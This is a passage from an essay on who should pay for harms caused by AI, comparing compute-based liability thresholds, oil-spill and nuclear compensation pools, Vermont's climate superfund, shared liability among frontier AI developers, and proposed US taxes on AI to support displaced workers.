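Suppose the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train its model. The small firm would have to use more than 10²⁴ to become a provider. Its fine-tuning took only 3 × 10²⁰, a ten-thousandth of the original training, but that was enough to remove the warning that would have saved the bees. A firm that used half as much computing as the laboratory to teach the model Portuguese would be a provider, even if its work had nothing to do with any accident.

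Turning the threshold into a sliding scale doesn't help. If each party owed a share of the damage equal to its share of the total computing, a modifier exactly at the threshold, using a third as much computing as the original model, would owe a quarter. The spraying firm would owe $12 of the $120,000.

The measure also depends on things other than the modifier's conduct. A modification that takes 10²⁴ operations uses half as much computing as a model that took 2 × 10²⁴, but only a tenth as much as one that took 10²⁵, so the same work would make a firm a provider in the first case and not in the second. If three firms modified a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original's computing, they would together add 90 per cent without any of them passing the threshold.

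A better test of contribution would compare how the model behaves before and after the change. An engineer could give both versions the same hundred spraying jobs and count how often each warns about bees. If the original warns 95 times and the modified version only twice, the small firm's part in the accident is fairly clear, however little computing it used. The test for a substantial modification in the EU's product liability rules is closer to this comparison.

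How much computing a developer used is a better guide to its capacity than to its responsibility. A company that can afford a third of the training for a large model can usually afford to document its work and buy insurance, while the five people who fine-tuned the spraying model may be unable to do either. That is a good reason to spare them the paperwork, but they are still just as responsible for the harm to the bees.

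## Harms that cannot be traced: levies and compensation funds

An engineer can find out why the bees died by running two versions of the spraying model side by side, but nobody can run such a test on a general rise in fraud. Suppose a state recorded 10,000 telephone frauds a year before cheap voice-cloning tools appeared and 13,000 a year afterwards. Statisticians may agree that AI explains the extra 3,000. But if the cases look alike, each victim has only a 23 per cent chance of being one of the 3,000. Civil courts normally require victims to show that AI more likely than not caused their loss, so all 13,000 would lose in court, including the 3,000 whom AI did harm.

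A victim who could prove that the caller used a cloned voice would still have to find out whose model made it. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Women had developed cancer after their mothers took a hormone drug during pregnancy, and they couldn't tell which of many companies had made the pills. The court let them collect from the major manufacturers according to market share. That was a sensible way to apply the contribution principle because the companies all sold the same drug. Market share is a poorer guide to an AI developer's part in the harm, because some models are easier to use for fraud than others.

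Some contributions to harm are too indirect for any court to impose liability. Weil imagines a developer that publishes details of an advanced model, which leads rivals to rush out carelessly made products. Someone injured by a rival's product could not plausibly sue the first developer, even though publishing the details made the injury more likely.

Job loss is hard for a different reason. An insurer that replaced thirty claims clerks with AI agents is easy to identify, but it gained lawfully, so people who think that only an unjust gain creates a duty to pay have nobody to charge. A graduate whom no insurer hires may have lost as much as the clerks, but she can't even point to an employer, because no company dismissed her.

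Investigators may well find the firm that caused a catastrophe, but the firm will not have enough assets to pay the damages. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and by one estimate the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

A compensation fund can deal with all these cases by collecting from a whole group under a general rule. Charging that group still requires a justification, and existing funds rely on different ones.

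### Funds for carbon, oil and radiation

Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of May 2024 applies the contribution principle to an industry. According to VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026), large fossil fuel companies must pay the share of the state's adaptation costs attributable to the fuel they produced and refined between 1995 and 2024. Only companies responsible for more than 1 billion tonnes of emissions owe anything. If Vermont put the relevant costs at $1 billion, a company with 2 per cent of the emissions that the law counts would owe $20 million, and nobody would have to link the company to a particular flood.

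A lawyer defending the act called it a "one-time financial assessment". Charging companies once for past production limits the act's effect on behaviour, because they cannot go back and produce less.

Vermont's act may not survive. The US Chamber of Commerce and the federal government have both challenged it, and a federal judge heard arguments in March 2026. Both cases were still undecided in late October (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*). On 31 August, another federal court struck down a similar New York law that would have raised $75 billion over 25 years (Sidley, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act*). The court held that the federal Clean Air Act preempts such a law, and that a state can't bill foreign producers without intruding on foreign affairs. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted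 by CAA* (2026) expects the ruling to feature prominently in the Vermont cases. The ruling doesn't bind the Vermont court, but both courts must follow the same earlier appeal decision.

Under the international scheme described in IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the shipowner pays first for oil spills from tankers. The owner is strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as acts of war, and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. The owner's liability is capped at an amount that rises with the size of the ship, up to $119.3 million for the largest. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately or recklessly.

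If the owner can't pay, or the damage exceeds the cap, the 1992 Fund covers the rest, up to a combined limit of $269.7 million per spill. The limit is $997 million in the 33 countries that have joined a supplementary fund. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute at a flat rate per tonne.

Suppose a tanker of 40,000 gross tons causes $200 million of damage. The owner's cap is about $35 million, so the 1992 Fund pays the other $165 million. Contributors received about 1.45 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, according to IOPC Funds (2025). An importer that received 10 million of those tonnes would owe about $1.1 million.

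This scheme charges those who contributed to the harm first and those who benefit second, the order that Baatz proposed. The importers had no part in the spill, but they gain from moving oil by sea. Governments have run the scheme for more than 45 years, through over 150 incidents, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), so charging innocent beneficiaries is at least workable. Charging by the tonne helps, because nobody has to work out how much the importers gained.

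To claim from the 1992 Fund, victims of an oil spill have to show that the oil came from a tanker, but they don't have to identify the tanker. When tar washed up on Israel's coast in February 2021, investigators couldn't establish which ship had spilled the oil. The Fund accepted the case and has since levied £7 million from oil importers. For a large spill, each importer's share depends on how much oil it received in the year before the spill, so it can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards.

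American nuclear operators insure one another. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, and after that Congress decides whether to provide more.

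After a $5 billion nuclear accident, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators about $47 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million. The pool charges every reactor equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the operator whose reactor failed would pay it no more per reactor than operators with perfect records.

The victims at least get their money quickly. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, long before any court had decided who was at fault.

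None of the three principles quite explains the nuclear pool. It is closest to general average, the shipping rule under which everyone on a voyage shares a loss, because the operators pay for taking part in the same dangerous activity. In return, their liability is capped. Weil rejects this model for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a reactor safe, but they don't yet know how to make the most advanced AI models safe.

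### An AI superfund

Frazier would apply Vermont's approach to public money spent on recovering from AI-assisted cyberattacks. If a state's recovery costs rose by $100 million a year and economists attributed 30 per cent of the rise to AI, developers would owe $30 million. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it looks because a few companies dominate the market. In 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 of the large general-purpose models, and some of these had more than 100 million users a month.

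If the state divided a $30 million bill by number of users, a developer with half the users would pay $15 million. The state would collect the money after the damage and spend it on public recovery, so a shop that lost its own data might receive nothing directly.

Frazier hopes that the prospect of having to pay will persuade developers to hold back models that are likely to help attackers. Dividing the cost among developers by number of users gives them little reason to do so, because a developer that spent heavily on blocking hackers would pay as much as an equally popular one that made no effort to block them. Charging for detected misuse could be worse, since developers could pay less by not looking for misuse.

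An independent test like the one for the spraying model would work better. Suppose two developers have equal numbers of users, and one model carries out 5 of every 100 hacking requests while the other carries out 20. The first developer could pay $6 million of the $30 million and the second $24 million. This measure is still rough, but each developer could reduce its share by making its model safer.

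Frazier's other charge would fall on large companies that shed workers by rushing to adopt AI, unless they invest proportionately in the social safety net. A company could save money by introducing AI gradually or by paying for retraining. The state would need to know how many jobs each company had cut because of AI, and companies would have an incentive to attribute the cuts to something else.

The New York ruling is only a partial warning for an AI superfund, because the Clean Air Act does not cover chatbots. But a state might be unable to bill a Chinese developer, and Congress could pass a law overriding state charges on AI.

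### Making developers pay for one another's catastrophes

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, by the legal scholar Ben Gil Friedman (2025), proposes a plan that resembles the nuclear pool without the caps. If a leading developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

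Suppose a developer causes $200 billion of damage and can pay only $80 billion. Four other developers, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, split the remaining $120 billion in proportion to their scores, so they pay $48 billion, $36 billion, $24 billion and $12 billion. Victims would receive that money only after a court had held the first developer liable and it had run out of assets, which could take years. A fund that made early payments, as the insurers did at Three Mile Island, would help victims more.

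Friedman's plan mainly changes the incentives of rivals to the developer that causes the damage, because that developer loses everything it has with or without the plan. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe each year, the rival with the highest score faces an expected cost of $480 million a year, which gives it good reason to monitor the others. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on audits and perhaps set up a mutual insurer that charges safer members less. Competition law might restrict this cooperation, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

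The usual worry about shared liability is that developers will take more risks if others help to pay. Making the responsible developer pay until it has nothing left largely addresses this. But Friedman would consider exceptions, such as for a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. Any developer could claim to be that company, so the exception could weaken the rule when it was needed. Friedman also suggests that the rivals' payments could be loans that the responsible developer must repay, which seems safer.

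The plan has two limits. It applies only after a court finds someone liable, so it wouldn't help the 13,000 fraud victims. Even the whole industry couldn't pay for another $16 trillion pandemic.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses would charge developers before such a catastrophe, but how much harm the damages could reflect depends on how common near misses are. If the largest insurable harm is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, damages could reflect a harm of up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

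### Taxing AI to support displaced workers

In 2026 several members of Congress proposed charging AI companies to fund help for people who lose their jobs. The most direct proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in August with two colleagues. It would tax large AI companies on either their revenue from AI or the value of the tokens they sell (tokens are the small pieces of text developers use to measure usage). The rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), and would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent.

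A company with $1 billion of AI revenue and tokens worth $1.2 billion would owe $30 million on its revenue, since the token tax would be only $24 million. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using both measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. Casar adds in *The American Prospect* that such a tax works even if employers lay people off before AI companies make a profit. This avoids the biggest problem with charging developers according to their net gain.

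Open-weight models need a separate rule because their developers may earn nothing from them. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. The tax would then fall on the company that made the decision, but an insurer, for example, could say that it was already reorganising its claims department and that installing a model at the same time was a coincidence.

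Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and start its fund with $30 billion from the Treasury (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)). Kelly's office presents the bill as a charge on the companies that benefit most from AI. The tax on excess profits fits that description, though a developer that is still losing money would not pay it. The advertising tax is closer to the capacity principle, because it applies to money that may have little to do with AI.

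Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would make a one-time transfer of stock, giving the government half of each company's AI business. A public fund would hold the stock and pay Americans an annual dividend of 5 per cent of its value. This would capture gains in share prices before they appear as profits. If the fund held half of OpenAI and Anthropic at recent valuations of $1.25 trillion and $1.4 trillion, the dividend would be about $66 billion a year, or $195 for each American.

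The bills differ greatly in how they would help a claims clerk who earned $800 a week. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the bill in the table that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October.

| Sponsor | What the clerk would get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | A publicly funded job, if there is a suitable one nearby | After a state, city or other body receives a grant to create it |
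| Kelly | At least $600 a week for 26 weeks | On losing her job |
| Wyden | Unemployment benefit for 52 weeks instead of 26 | If the jobless rate has jumped |
| Sanders | About $195 a year | Every year, whether or not she loses her job |

None of these payments requires the clerk to prove that AI took her job. That is their main advantage over a lawsuit, but it also means the money would go to many people AI hadn't harmed.

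Sanders has a different reason for paying everyone. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports his argument that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* similarly treats an AI tax partly as compensation for work and data that companies took without consent. If taking the data was wrong, this argument could satisfy someone who thinks companies should pay only when they have gained unjustly. But the companies would then owe everyone whose writing or pictures went into the models. A retired novelist might have a stronger claim than an unemployed clerk, so the argument supports a dividend for the public better than a fund for the unemployed.

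Casar also wants the tax to offset the advantage that the tax system gives to machines. Suppose an employer pays a worker $50,000 plus $3,825 in payroll tax, and an AI service could do the same job for $52,000. Without payroll tax the employer would keep the worker, but with it the AI is $1,825 cheaper. A 3 per cent levy that the developer passed on in full would add $1,560 to the price of the AI, so saving the job would take a rate just above 3.5 per cent. If the AI cost only $5,000, no rate anyone has proposed would save the job, and the levy would only raise money.

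### Is it fair to charge the whole industry?

Any shared fund makes some careful firms pay for careless ones. In the nuclear pool, an operator that had never had an accident could owe $47 million per reactor for another operator's. The oil scheme reduces the problem by making the shipowner pay first. An AI fund could do the same by requiring deployers and developers to carry insurance and using the common pool only for damage above the insured amount.

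Charging riskier firms more is fairer still, if regulators can measure risk. Friedman's proposed measures mostly track size. A developer that halved the chance of a catastrophe by improving its safeguards would pay as much as before, and one that used extra computing power for safety tests might pay more. For the levy to reflect risk, independent test results would have to count for a good part of the score.

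Mutual monitoring has a precedent in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. AI developers may find this harder because they compete directly and have trade secrets to protect from one another. They would probably need outside inspectors who could report on safety without revealing how a model works.

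Even with good monitoring, careful firms will sometimes pay for damage they did nothing to cause. But if they don't pay, the victims will, and the victims didn't build AI models or earn anything from selling them.

The levies for displaced workers have a weaker link to harm than any of these pools. A hospital that uses AI to read more scans with the same staff would generate as much tax as an insurer that spent the same amount on AI to replace its clerks. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that AI has so far made workers more productive instead of replacing them. If Bray is right, most of the tax would fall on uses that put nobody out of work.

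A supporter of Casar's bill, the computer scientist Serena Booth, replies that the tax will raise little revenue if the fears about jobs are wrong. That isn't obviously true. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 3 per cent tax on all of it would have raised $510 million that quarter, even with no rise in unemployment. AI companies would also pay a higher rate if mass unemployment were caused by a banking crisis they had no part in.

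A levy on use is easier to defend as a charge on those who gain. Oil importers pay by the tonne, even for oil that arrives safely. But the oil scheme charges large buyers, while the AI bills mostly charge sellers. A fund that also charged companies spending more than, say, $10 million a year on AI would reach some of the customers who hold much of the gain, without billing millions of small users.

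The objection that past conduct was lawful is strongest against Vermont's act, which charges companies for fuel they sold legally up to thirty years ago. The court that struck down New York's law did not decide this question because it had already found another reason to reject the law. American courts have sometimes allowed such charges. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law existed, partly because the companies and their customers had profited from the miners' work. But in 1998 it refused to let Congress charge retired miners' health care to a company that had stopped mining coal in the 1960s.

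Most of this dispute is avoidable for AI. If Congress passed a levy now on AI use from next year, developers and their customers could plan for it and would have a reason to change what they do. The dispute would return if a state waited until 2040 to charge developers for the models they are releasing today.
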